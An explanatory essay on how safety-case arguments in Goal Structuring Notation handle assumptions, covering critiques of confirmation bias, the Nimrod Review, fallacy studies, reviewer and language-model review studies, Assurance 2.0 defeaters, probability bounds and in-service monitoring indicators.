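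Anyone who formalises GSN has to choose an interpretation of context elements. Graydon cites an earlier formalisation of GSN patterns, by Matsuno and Taguchi, in which context elements declare types and variables, as in a programming language. SCSC's later conversion to OMG's format turns a context element into a claim only if it is worded as a statement. In the insulin pump argument, the sentence about delivery modes would become a claim and the list of credible hazards would not, although the argument needs both lists to be complete. A program that listed every claim in the converted file would therefore leave out the hazard list.

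## Do assumptions hide claims that nobody has verified?

The first part of the SCSC standard, written for novices, introduces the assumption element with a single example, "All credible hazards have been identified". The assumption is attached to a strategy of arguing that engineers have eliminated all hazards. The example illustrates critics' concerns about safety cases well, because the whole argument depends on this assumption and the notation does not require evidence for it.

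### What the example takes for granted

Call the hazards on the list L and the credible hazards of the system H. The goals beneath the strategy show, at best, that engineers have eliminated everything in L, but the conclusion is about everything in H. To get from one to the other, the argument needs

H ⊆ L

which means that no credible hazard is missing from the list. Only the assumption supplies this step, as it would in the argument about the press.

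The assumption that a hazard list is complete is a strong one. Suppose a system has 20 credible hazards and the team has a 95% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance that the list is complete is then 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For a 95% chance of a complete list, the team would need about a 99.7% chance of finding each hazard. In practice, the chances of finding different hazards are not independent, but a team that is good at finding hazards can still easily miss one.

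The word "credible" makes the statement easier to defend but less useful. If an omitted hazard later causes an accident, the author can reply that nobody would have thought it credible at the time.

Under SCSC's separate guidance on assurance cases, the truth of an assertion made without evidence should be self-evident to practitioners in the field. An assumption that unguarded drive belts can injure hands would meet this condition in any factory, but an assumption that a hazard list is complete would not, since anyone who has worked on hazard analysis knows that such lists have gaps. SCSC's teaching example therefore seems to fail SCSC's own condition, which is a further reason to make completeness a goal, as Graydon did for the insulin pump.

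An author could misuse an assumption more crudely. Suppose the goal that a press is acceptably safe is supported by a goal that the press has a user manual, with the manual as evidence and an assumption that any press with a user manual is acceptably safe. The argument is valid and follows GSN's notation rules, but no reviewer would accept it. The assumption about hazards has the same role in its argument, but a reviewer is less likely to object because it sounds reasonable.

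### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who studies accidents in complex systems, thinks the problem lies in arguing for safety at all. In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of slides from about 2011, she wrote that somebody can always construct an argument that a system is safe, even if it is dangerous, and can always find evidence for it. She attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes or wants to show, and to interpret evidence in that light. Engineers who set out to prove that a system is safe will concentrate on whatever shows that it is. She proposes that certification no longer be based on arguments for safety.

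The bias could affect the hazard list directly. An author who needs the list to be complete has a reason to stop looking for hazards once the list looks adequate, and can then state as an assumption that it is complete.

The case's assessors may share the bias. In a 2014 mailing-list thread, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Andrew Rae summarised Leveson as suggesting that a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people who present the evidence, when the regulator ought to act as an adversary. If so, the regulator isn't looking for the missing hazard either.

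Leveson prefers to start from the ways a system could become dangerous. Her method, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), begins with a model of who or what controls each part of the system. Analysts then look for ways that control could fail to keep the system safe. She reports that analysts who used it on a missile defence system found so many scenarios for an accidental launch that deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. According to Leveson, fault trees and other standard techniques could not have found them.

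This is her account of her own method, and the slides give few details. It is still relevant because any team would have listed accidental launch as a hazard. The missile system's engineers could have been right to assume that they had identified all credible hazards, yet unaware of many ways in which a listed hazard could occur. An argument that divides each hazard into its causes must also assume that all the causes have been identified, and authors may not think to write that assumption down.

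Leveson also says that software-related accidents usually result from flawed requirements, which often rest on incomplete or wrong assumptions about how the controlled system operates. Testing the software against its requirements cannot reveal such a mistake, because the software does what the requirements specify.

Leveson's broader evidence against safety cases is weaker. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) restricted the term "safety case" to an argument for why a system is safe. Wilkinson, a consultant who replied in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, picked out her statement that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates than others. But offshore drilling is dangerous for many reasons unrelated to safety cases. An industry may also have safety cases because it had accidents. Hawkins (2025)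 writes in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* that they developed in response to disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

Her better criticism is that there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, although a lack of evidence for a method is not evidence of harm. Others in the field support the charge of bias. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult, or even impossible. *Probative Blindness*, a paper on safety work in organisations, describes activities that raise people's confidence in safety out of proportion to what they learn about real problems. Skilled and well-meaning engineers can do such work for years. Agreeing on the wording of an assumption that nobody then investigates would be a small example.

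### The Nimrod Review

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all fourteen people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, assessed the aircraft's safety case in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). In passages that Hawkins quotes, he called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors, missed the key dangers and was virtually worthless as a safety tool.

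Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. This assumption is the conclusion of the safety case itself, unlike an assumption about a hazard list or a calibrated sensor. The people preparing the safety case were collecting documents to support something they already believed, so they would have seen missing evidence as missing paperwork. A long service record is some evidence of safety, but it cannot show that a rare combination of faults will never occur, and it is weak evidence about equipment that engineers have since added or allowed to age.

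He also thought that starting a GSN diagram from the goal that an aircraft is acceptably safe may lead its authors towards a conclusion they have already assumed, and give them confidence when they should be looking for uncertainties and gaps.

Leveson and Hawkins draw opposite lessons from the Review. In her slides, Leveson says the investigation placed primary responsibility for the accident on the use of safety cases. *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, a paper that cites her work, says the Review treated safety cases only as a major contributor, and repeats its phrase "culture of paper safety".

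Hawkins quotes Haddon-Cave's view that XV230 would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared "with proper skill, care and attention". This view counts against Leveson's reading, because it implies that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger. But it gives defenders of the method little support, since one organisation wrote an incompetent case, others accepted it, and the aircraft kept flying.

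### Three safety cases and two readers

The Nimrod was one case, and an investigator examined it after a fatal accident. Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, looked for faulty reasoning in safety cases that had not led to an accident. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and chose the three that a reader without expert knowledge of the industry could follow:

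- A plan by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, to reduce the vertical distance between aircraft.
- A store for radioactive waste in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland, which the authors of the case expected to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years.
- A preliminary EUROCONTROL study of a single safety case for the whole of its members' airspace.

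Two of the four researchers separately read each case and noted any reasoning that seemed faulty. They then compared notes and agreed on which comments identified real fallacies.

| Safety case | What they read | Reader A | Reader B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical distance | Nine pages of GSN | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Opalinus Clay | 22 pages of text | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
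| Whole airspace | Two pages of GSN | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

The most common mistake in the first case was evidence that did not support the claim directly above it. For example, four premises were meant to show that the flight crew training design was valid, but three were only claims that somebody had specified parts of the training.

The two GSN arguments contained far more fallacies than the argument in plain text, but this does not show that GSN causes bad reasoning. Both GSN arguments were preliminary and came from the same organisation, and a diagram may make mistakes easier to see. Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments and did not judge whether any of the systems was safe.

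Of the 45 agreed fallacies in the three cases, only 8 were found by both readers. In the first case, the readers differed partly because reader A stopped marking one repeated type of fallacy after the first few instances, while reader B marked every one. Excluding that type, A found 10 fallacies and B found 3, with none in common.

The overlap between the two readers' findings gives a rough estimate of how many fallacies both missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate an animal population from two samples. In the whole-airspace case, B found 4 of A's 10 fallacies. If B found about 40% of all the fallacies, the 8 that B found would be 40% of about 20. The readers found 14 between them, so they missed about 6. The numbers are very small, and the calculation assumes that all fallacies are equally easy to find, but a third reader would probably have found some that both missed.

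Greenwell and colleagues then compiled a list of 33 fallacies, in eight categories, for safety engineers without training in logic. They drew on five general lists, leaving out fallacies they thought unlikely to appear in safety arguments. One category is the unsupported assertion, which they define as a claim stated without evidence, and the definition of an assumption element is very close to this.

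Their sample entry, "arguing from ignorance", is even closer. The example begins "All of the credible hazards have been identified" and adds that there is no evidence of any others. They call this fallacious because the author describes no search for further hazards, but would accept it if the author cited a sufficiently exhaustive search that found none. SCSC's version avoids the fallacy only because it gives no reason for its claim.

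Reviewers cannot use Greenwell and colleagues' list of fallacies to detect the bias that concerns Leveson. The list leaves out wishful thinking because an author is very unlikely to write it down, and it assumes that authors do not try to deceive. A reviewer may therefore find no fallacy in an argument whose author stopped looking for hazards too early.

The Opalinus Clay case assumes that future people who disturb the waste will have only present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues noted that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant, but that it was hard to imagine an argument without this assumption. Reader A had raised three points about the case, and the readers later agreed that one, labelled as arguing from ignorance, was not a fallacy. Greenwell and colleagues do not say which, but it was probably this one, because the other two concern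 missing evidence. Some assumptions, like this one, cannot be verified, and the best an author can do is state them clearly.

### Do reviewers notice a bad assumption?

Greenwell and colleagues' 2006 paper describes only a plan for controlled trials in which students and engineers would look for fallacies with and without the list. The later studies below addressed different questions.

Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) interviewed nine of the 45 people they invited for *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* The nine included software developers, safety analysts, assessors from a US federal agency and researchers. Three said that writing a safety case makes a team think about safety more rigorously. One, a safety analyst with 25 years of experience, described coming across an assumption while writing and asking, "But do we have evidence that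 it is true?" Some participants also worried that manufacturers could overlook or omit aspects of safety because of confirmation bias or a conflict of interest.

These are the opinions of nine volunteers, who may like safety cases more than the 36 people who did not take part. The analyst's remark is also about the author of a case, and a reviewer who was not there when the author had the doubt sees only the finished sentence.

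Reviewers also have a lot to read. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a safety case for air traffic control can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. It also repeats Kelly's warning that reviewers who have to dig the argument out of such documents may end up commenting on its presentation. Safety case writers may make this worse by assuming reviewers know the system as well as its developers do.

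Yu and colleagues tested whether language models could help review GSN arguments. They turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts based on the rules, and had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review arguments from healthcare, automotive engineering and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. Most of the models did relatively well, with DeepSeek-R1 first and GPT-4.1 second. But the models sometimes reported problems that did not exist or wrote comments too general to help an author, and Yu and colleagues concluded that human reviewers were still necessary.

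All four models are now old, so newer ones may do better. The study's measures are a more lasting limitation, because a review can be coherent, useful and informative and still accept a false assumption. To learn how often reviewers miss false assumptions, researchers would have to insert some into otherwise good arguments and count how many reviewers object. Neither Cheng and colleagues nor Yu and colleagues did this, so their results don't show whether writing an assumption down makes anyone more likely to catch it.

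### The case for writing assumptions down

Defenders of explicit assumptions argue that leaving them unwritten is worse. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, a paper on using GSN to manage changes to a system, reports that in many existing safety cases "assumptions are often implicit", and that anyone updating these cases has to work out what was assumed. If nobody has written down that only trained staff will use a machine, engineers may not think to revise the safety case when the factory starts to employ temporary workers. If the assumption is written down, the next engineer can at least challenge it.

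Reviewers can still find an assumption that nobody wrote down. In the whole-airspace study, both arguments left out what happens when one controller hands an aircraft over to another in the next region, so they depended on the unstated assumption that regions that are safe separately are safe together. Both of Greenwell and colleagues' readers noticed this by asking what was missing. The two readers agreed on only eight fallacies, and this assumption accounts for two of them. Writing assumptions down probably helps most with those that an outsider would not think of, such as that a fault tree covers only ten hours of operation.

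Another reply is that certification by checklist also rests on assumptions. John Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes writing a standard as constructing a generic safety case. A committee debates which evidence is enough for a class of systems, but it generally does not write down the argument. A manufacturer that follows the standard then relies on the committee's assumption that the required activities are sufficient, and also assumes that its product resembles those the committee had in mind. Neither the manufacturer nor the regulator can find these assumptions in the certification documents.

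Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld, made a similar point about bias in the 2014 thread. If confirmation bias is such a serious problem, he asked, why do the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the US regulator not suffer from it too? They also work from evidence the applicant has prepared. A participant in a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, knew of companies that submit the same cases for the same equipment under both systems, and saw no systematic bias among assessors who work with safety cases. These are experienced people's impressions, not measurements. It is also possible that the civil aviation engineers do suffer from confirmation bias.

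Another engineer in the same thread described a case where the evidence overturned the conclusion he had intended to reach. He was preparing a safety argument for an emergency door release on a passenger train, and he expected to show that it made the train safer because an inquiry into the Waterfall rail accident in Australia had recommended it. The evidence showed that the device increased the overall risk, and that removing or disabling it would reduce the risk. He admitted that an author can ignore unfavourable evidence. His example shows that an honest author can escape the bias, but it doesn't show how many do.

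Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who work on safety cases at the University of York, reject some of the criticisms as based on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. But they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection.

Hawkins argues in his 2025 paper that the fault lies in how engineers work, and that they do not need new notations or tools. Drawing on criticisms by Leveson and Haddon-Cave, he identifies three bad habits: looking for support for a conclusion chosen in advance, writing the safety case after the design is finished, and treating it as paperwork. He proposes changing the order of work. Engineers would still follow Kelly's six steps, but after writing each level of the argument, they would look for reasons it might be wrong before adding the next, and treat its claims as proposals until they had done so.

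His worked example, another insulin pump, shows why this stop is necessary. The hazard log in the first draft of the argument lists only low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The pump that he and his colleagues described in 2011 had two more hazards, electric shock and an allergic reaction to the materials. Hawkins calls the new example simplified, so the shorter list is not a mistake. But the first draft, with a goal for each of its three hazards, looks just as complete as the earlier argument did with five. Readers will notice the difference only if they remember the longer list or stop to search for more hazards.

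### Which parts of the objection survive?

Leveson is right that an argument can support an unsafe system and that the argument's author is a poor judge of it. But an applicant who fills in a checklist also wants approval, so bias is a reason to have independent, critical reviewers under any certification system. Her evidence does not show that safety cases produce more bias than the alternatives, and the research above does not show that they produce less.

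The objection to the assumption element itself is narrower and harder to answer. Hawkins is probably right that better habits would matter more than new symbols, but SCSC's rules and teaching examples help form those habits. A novice who copies the standard's example will put the most important claim in the argument into the one type of statement that needs no evidence. The early check for unsupported claims will not catch it, and a reviewer with 500 pages to read may not question it either.

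An author can reduce this risk by asking, before recording a statement as an assumption, whether the conclusion would fall if the statement were false and whether anyone could check it before the system enters service. The completeness of a hazard list should be a goal, because the conclusion depends on it and a team can check it to a useful degree by searching again with a different method or asking people who did not write the list. The Swiss engineers' assumption about the tools of people in the distant future belongs in an assumption element, because the conclusion depends on it but nobody can check it before the system enters service.

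## How can an assumption be checked?

The evidence needed to check an assumption depends on what the assumption is about. Most assumptions in safety cases concern the system, its environment, its users, the analysis behind the evidence, or the independence of the system's parts.

| Subject | Example | Evidence that could settle it | What the evidence may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | The pressure sensor stays in calibration | Calibration records from sensors in service | Drift in sensors older than any on record |
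| The environment | The press stands in a dry room between 5°C and 35°C | A year of readings from a logger in the room | A hotter summer |
| The users | Only trained staff operate the press | Shift logs compared with training records | People who never sign the log |
| The analysis | No flight lasts longer than the ten hours in the fault tree | The airline's schedules | Diversions, or a new route |
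| Independence of parts | No more than 0.02% of failures affect both channels | A search for shared causes, and failure records | Any shared cause that nobody thought of |

Engineers can usually check assumptions about the system and the analysis before the system enters service, because they already have the hardware and the calculations. Assumptions about users are harder to check because people may behave differently after a trial ends. For example, workers who follow a cleaning procedure in their first week may have found a shortcut by their tenth.

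A single shared power supply refutes an assumption of independence, but no inspection can rule out every shared cause. Aircraft engineers look for shared causes in three ways, described in SAE International's ARP4761 guidelines. They examine each zone of the aircraft for equipment that could damage its neighbours. They trace events such as a bird strike or a burst tyre through every system in their path. They also look for mistakes in design, manufacture or maintenance that could affect every copy of a part.

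### The review, step by step

SCSC recommends reviewing an argument in "four steps, at least", and its guidance then adds a fifth. They deal with assumptions very differently:

1. Comprehension. The reviewer picks out the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence, and so ends up with a list of the assumptions the author wrote down.
2. Well-formedness. The reviewer looks for circular reasoning, loose fragments, and claims with nothing beneath them. An assumption passes.
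3. Expressive sufficiency. The reviewer asks whether a reader has enough information to understand the argument. A vague assumption may go back to its author at this step.
4. Criticism and defeat. The reviewer asks whether the premises are strong enough for the conclusion, and whether any known fact counts against them.
5. Auditing the evidence. The reviewer checks that the documents exist and support the claims. An assumption cites no documents, so there is nothing to audit.

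Only the fourth step is likely to reveal a false assumption. It is also harder than the first three, and SCSC suggests stopping a review when an earlier step goes badly. A confusing argument may therefore go back to its author several times before anyone checks whether its assumptions are true.

Several of SCSC's suggested questions for the fourth step help check assumptions. One is whether the claim is too narrow to support the decision, as with a system that is "safe on Tuesdays". Another is whether two pieces of evidence rely on the same flawed model of the system. A third is whether the system meets its objective comfortably or only just, which indicates how wrong an assumption can be before the claim fails.

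The reviewer can also find assumptions that the author never wrote down, by looking for circumstances in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. In SCSC's example, the premise is that a vehicle is travelling at 80 mph, and the conclusion is that the driver is breaking the speed limit. But the vehicle may be on a private road, so the argument needs the assumption that the road is public. SCSC adds that a critic can always find such a circumstance, and that reviewers need judgement to know when to stop. They also need to know the field well, because the diagram does not show possibilities like the private road.

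### Attaching a challenge to an assumption

Version 3's dialectic extension includes the Challenges arrow, which records an objection in the diagram. Suppose an argument about a press has the assumption "Only trained staff operate the press" near its top. A reviewer finds a shift log that names three temporary workers who have no training records. The reviewer adds a solution that refers to the log and draws a Challenges arrow from the solution to the assumption. If the objection stands, the reviewer puts a cross through the assumption to mark it as defeated.

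The plant manager may reply with certificates showing that the three workers took the course at another plant. They should challenge the arrow rather than the log, because the log is accurate and the mistake was inferring from it that the workers were untrained. SCSC warns that it is easy to attack evidence when the fault is in how somebody used it. If the reply succeeds, the cross moves from the assumption to the arrow.

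Version 3 does not specify when the cross should appear. In SCSC's worked example, a challenge defeats its target at once and a successful reply restores it. SCSC also allows a process in which a challenge only raises a doubt that somebody must resolve. A team has to choose one, or its members will disagree about what an unanswered challenge means.

If the challenge stands, experts must decide how much of the argument it affects, and SCSC suggests recording their reasons in the text that accompanies the diagram. The worked example includes challenges to goals, a solution and a strategy, but none to an assumption, so it does not show what happens to the goals that inherited one. For the press, somebody would have to check each of these goals. The goal about the guard may still hold, because the guard protects both trained and untrained workers. The goal about cleaning probably fails if its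 evidence depends on workers knowing how to isolate the power first.

A finished argument can still contain unanswered challenges, which SCSC says may represent residual doubts that somebody has accepted. It can also contain failed challenges, which are worth keeping because they distinguish an assumption that withstood a serious challenge from one that nobody has questioned.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

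Challenges are optional in GSN but necessary for completing a case in Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's stricter method of building assurance cases. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), they consider a case complete when it is indefeasible, meaning that its developers have dealt with every doubt they could identify and are confident that no remaining credible doubt would change the decision to deploy the system.

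The method is also stricter than GSN about unsupported conditions. When a step in the argument works only under some condition, the developer writes that condition as a "side-claim" and must support it with its own argument and evidence. For a hazard analysis, Bloomfield and Rushby's example side-claims are that a competent team did the work and followed accepted practice. Developers can produce evidence for these, though they are weaker than the claim that the hazard list is complete.

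A defeater in Assurance 2.0 is a node that states a doubt about another part of the case. It may start as vaguely as "I think there is something wrong here" and become more specific as people investigate. The developers can then refute the defeater, change the argument or the system so that the problem disappears, or accept the problem as a residual risk.

Software works out the consequences of a defeater by fixed rules, whereas SCSC relies on expert judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby give each claim one of three values: true, false or unsupported. When somebody attaches a defeater, the claim it affects and every claim that depends on that claim become unsupported until somebody refutes the defeater or deals with the problem. If the defeater turns out to be correct, the claim stays unsupported rather than becoming false, since it may be true for other reasons. A single vague doubt can therefore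 make the top claim unsupported, which is inconvenient for the developers but makes the doubt hard to ignore.

Bloomfield and Rushby single out missing assumptions as an interesting special case. They borrow the philosopher Slavoj Žižek's phrase "unknown knowns" for things that people take for granted without noticing. When a defeater exposes one, the developers can add the missing assumption and, "possibly", a supporting argument with evidence. If they add only the assumption, they have responded to the doubt without showing that the assumption is true.

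Sometimes no evidence can remove the doubt about an assumption. Suppose engineers design a system to survive two faults, and past experience suggests that two is enough. They could assume that there will never be more than two faults and attach a probability to the assumption. Or they could record the possibility of a third fault as an unresolved defeater on that step of the argument. Bloomfield and Rushby prefer the defeater as the more open way to acknowledge the concern. It then goes on a list of residual doubts, and experts assess each one by multiplying its likelihood by the harm it could cause.

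Small residual doubts can add up. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of static analysis, in which a program searches software for faults without running it. The program raises many alarms that people must dismiss by hand. Each wrongly dismissed alarm may matter very little, but together they could cause failures unacceptably often.

### Validating assumptions about aircraft

Aircraft manufacturers check assumptions during development, whether or not anyone draws a safety argument. In SAE International's ARP4754B (2023), a set of guidelines for developing civil aircraft and their systems, validation means making sure that the requirements are correct and complete, and it includes checking the assumptions behind them. Under these guidelines, engineers should state each assumption explicitly, tell the people who need to know about it, and justify it with data, whereas GSN requires only that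 they state it.

The data for checking an assumption can come from reviews, analysis, tests, or experience with similar aircraft. Where a wrong assumption could seriously reduce safety, engineers can also show that the design limits the resulting harm, which is often easier than proving the assumption.

A company can test an assumption and still get it wrong. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted movement of the horizontal stabiliser, the tail surface that helps to hold the nose up or down. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing had moved the stabiliser in a simulator and watched pilots respond, but it had not simulated the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. On both flights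 the false reading also set off several other warnings, and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

Bloomfield and Rushby blame the accidents on Boeing's failure to follow established safety requirements and on weak oversight by the US regulator. The simulator tests also show a more general problem with checking assumptions about people. Boeing checked how pilots respond to a moving stabiliser, but the aircraft's safety depended on how they respond when other alarms are also sounding.

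### The arithmetic of several assumptions

Probability gives a simple limit on how much doubt an assumption adds. Let G be the claim in a goal and A an assumption it relies on. Then

P(G) = P(G|A)·P(A) + P(G|not A)·P(not A)

where P(G|A) is the probability that the claim is true if the assumption is true. Usually nobody can estimate how likely the claim is if the assumption is false. But the second term cannot be negative, so leaving it out gives a lower limit:

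P(G) ≥ P(G|A)·P(A)

If the argument makes the claim 99% likely given the assumption, and the assumption is 95% likely, the claim is at least 94% likely.

Most arguments have more than one assumption. If ten assumptions are independent and each is 95% likely to hold, the probability that all ten hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If they are not independent, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their individual chances of failing, 10 × 5% = 50%, so all ten hold with probability at least 50%.

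| Assumptions, each 95% likely | Chance that all hold, if independent | Lowest possible chance that all hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 3 | 86% | 85% |
| 5 | 77% | 75% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 20 | 36% | 0% |

For a 95% chance that all ten hold, whatever their dependence, each would have to be 99.5% likely.

Bloomfield and Rushby use both calculations, which they call the product and the sum of doubts, and expect reasonable estimates to lie between them. But the true figure can be higher than both. If one training programme makes all ten assumptions true or all ten false, the chance that they all hold is 95%.

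The same equation can help a team decide which assumption to check first. Rearranged, it gives the probability that the claim loses because the assumption is in doubt:

P(G|A) − P(G) = P(not A) · [P(G|A) − P(G|not A)]

The loss depends on how doubtful the assumption is and how much the claim needs it. Suppose a claim is 99% likely if all its assumptions hold. One assumption has a 20% chance of being false, but the claim would still be 95% likely without it, so the loss is 0.8 percentage points. Another has only a 2% chance of being false, but the claim would be 10% likely without it, so the loss is about 1.8 points. The team should check the second assumption first, even though it is much less likely to be false.

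The lower limit quickly becomes very pessimistic as an argument grows. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a claim that rests on four others, each 99% likely, which gives about 96% for the claim. With four layers of such steps, the claim rests on 256 items and the result falls below 8%. Modern aircraft are much safer than that figure suggests. They explain that the calculation ignores what makes these systems robust, including backup components and controllers that correct small errors within a few cycles. They use the numbers mainly to compare parts of a case and find where it is weak.

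### Doubts about the numbers

More elaborate methods try to produce a realistic figure for confidence instead of a lower limit. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) reviews twelve of them. Five use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of one statement depends on others. Six use Dempster–Shafer theory or one of its relatives, which distinguish disbelief in a claim from a lack of evidence about it. The twelfth uses weighted averages.

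The proposers had usually supported their methods with examples that gave plausible answers. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the examples where they could, changed them slightly, and looked for implausible results, which they found for nine of the twelve methods. Two of the other three had no example they could reproduce, and the third had an example that did not suit the exercise.

In six of the nine, the method could hide missing or contrary evidence. Suppose, for example, that an argument has a goal for each of 21 hazards, each goal gets a score from 1 to 5, and the top claim gets the average. If 20 hazards score 5 and the last scores 1 because nobody has dealt with it, the average is 4.8, and the system looks excellent despite the uncontrolled hazard.

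Only two of the methods had any empirical support. In a study of the first, 31 master's students judged the strength of arguments. When a student judged the same conclusion twice, the answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 categories on a five-point scale. The method's results differed from the students' judgements by about as much, but its designers had used the same data to set up and test the method. In a study of the second, 21 safety experts watched a presentation and answered a survey. Thirteen agreed that the method would make assessments more accurate, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had no data on accuracy on which to base their answers. Graydon and Holloway conclude that all such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system should enter service.

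*A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases* (Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina, 2021) responded with a method that calculates only a lower limit on belief in a conclusion, for much the same reason as the inequality above. Some earlier methods added in the chance that a conclusion is true even though a premise is false, so belief in the conclusion could stay high when a crucial premise was known to be false. The new method leaves that chance out, so an assumption with a probability of zero brings the lower limit down to zero. When Nešić and colleagues tested it on the altered examples that the earlier methods had handled badly, the results changed as they expected.

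This answers the objection about hidden evidence but does not show where a figure such as 95% for an assumption should come from. If an engineer's 95% estimates are accurate, about one in twenty of those assumptions should turn out to be false, but checking this requires a record of the assumptions and their outcomes. Without that record, the figure is an opinion, and the inequality is most useful for showing how quickly small doubts add up.

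### Checking after release

Some evidence exists only once a system is in use. SCSC's advice on keeping a safety case up to date does not specify what to measure. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposes a cycle of four activities for making these updates routine. Engineers identify the doubtful parts of the argument, including its assumptions, and link them to things they can measure. They monitor those measurements, analyse how the data affect their confidence in the argument, and respond by changing the system, its use or the safety case.

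The responses can follow rules written in advance. One of their examples removes the branch of an argument that depends on a failed assumption. Another calls for an engineer to inspect the evidence urgently when confidence in a branch falls below a threshold. The second rule needs a trustworthy measure of confidence, and Graydon and Holloway found implausible results from methods including an earlier one by the same three researchers. The first rule is safer because it needs only a measurement that contradicts the assumption.

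Trouble-free use can also support confidence in the next period of use. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a new type of aircraft that is initially believed, with 90% confidence, to have no critical faults. In their worst-case calculation, a record of failure-free flights supports a prediction covering up to about ten times as many flights in total. A thousand test flights would be far too few to cover the Airbus A320 series, which had made more than 150 million flights by 2019, but they could support a small fleet for its first few months. Those flights would then support a larger fleet for the next few months. This works only if the later flights are like the earlier ones, so an airline that starts using the aircraft on much shorter or hotter routes can't rely on the old record to the same extent.

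### One indicator, from assumption to alarm

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, requires monitoring through safety performance indicators. These are measurements with a threshold, each linked to a claim in the safety case. A measurement that crosses its threshold is evidence that the claim, or an assumption behind it, is false. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of deliveries a vehicle makes on time, is not linked to a safety claim.

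In this example, whose figures are invented, a company runs small driverless delivery vehicles in a town. Its safety case claims that the vehicles will injure a pedestrian no more than once in 5 million km. Trials suggest that when somebody steps out within a vehicle's stopping distance, an injury follows once in 10,000 times. The safety case assumes that people step out like this no more than once in 1,000 km. If that is true, the vehicles will cause at most about one injury in 10 million km, which is half the rate the claim allows.

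The company can use the vehicles' cameras to count these encounters. The fleet covers 10,000 km a week, so the assumption implies an average of at most ten encounters a week. The count will vary by chance, and an alarm set at eleven would often sound even if the assumption were true, so the company sets the threshold at 18. If the true average is ten and the encounters are independent, the count reaches 18 in about 1.4% of weeks, or one false alarm roughly every 70 weeks.

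If people actually step out twice as often as the company assumed, the average is 20 a week and the safety margin is gone. The alarm then has about a 70% chance of sounding in the first week and about a 91% chance of sounding within two weeks. If the company had relied on injuries instead, the first would have taken nearly ten years on average, because at that rate the fleet injures somebody once in 5 million km, or 500 weeks.

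The company also has to decide in advance what it will do when the alarm sounds. It might halve the vehicles' top speed that day, look at where the encounters happened, and revise the assumption and the part of the argument that depends on it. Without an agreed response, people may spend several weeks discussing whether the alarm is real.

Counting is the weakest part of this indicator. The vehicles can count only the pedestrians their cameras detect, so a fault in detection would lower the count and make the streets look safer. The company could have staff check the count against a random sample of the video. A weekly total may also hide one dangerous street outside a school among many quiet ones.

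Other assumptions are harder to monitor because the events they rule out are so rare. If a system runs for n hours without such an event, the operator can conclude with 95% confidence only that it happens less than about 3/n times an hour. To support an assumption of less than one event in a million hours, the operator would need 3 million hours without one. It is better to monitor something more common that comes before the event, such as disagreements between two sensors that should give the same reading.

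### When nobody can show that an assumption holds

If an assumption is successfully challenged, or nobody can find enough evidence for it, SCSC says the author should update the argument or deal with the shortfall another way, such as by adding safety controls. The five main choices are shown here for the assumption that only trained staff operate the press.

| Choice | For the press | Main drawback |
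|---|---|---|
| Support it as a goal | Gather training records and shift logs as evidence | The evidence may show that the assumption is false |
| Redesign so that nobody needs it | Fit a guard that stops the press whenever it is open, whoever is operating it | Cost, and new ways for the guard to fail |
| Narrow the claim | Claim safety only for shifts with a qualified supervisor | The plant may need the press at other times |
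| Bind the operator | Make training a condition of running the press | Somebody has to enforce the condition |
| Monitor it | Have staff badge in, and raise an alarm when an untrained person does | The alarm comes after the person has reached the press |

Redesign is usually the strongest choice, because a press that is safe for anyone does not depend on the training records. It is also the most expensive once the design is finished, so it is worth looking for doubtful assumptions early. Narrowing the claim costs little, but it protects people only if somebody tells the operator and makes sure that the untrained night shift stops using the press.

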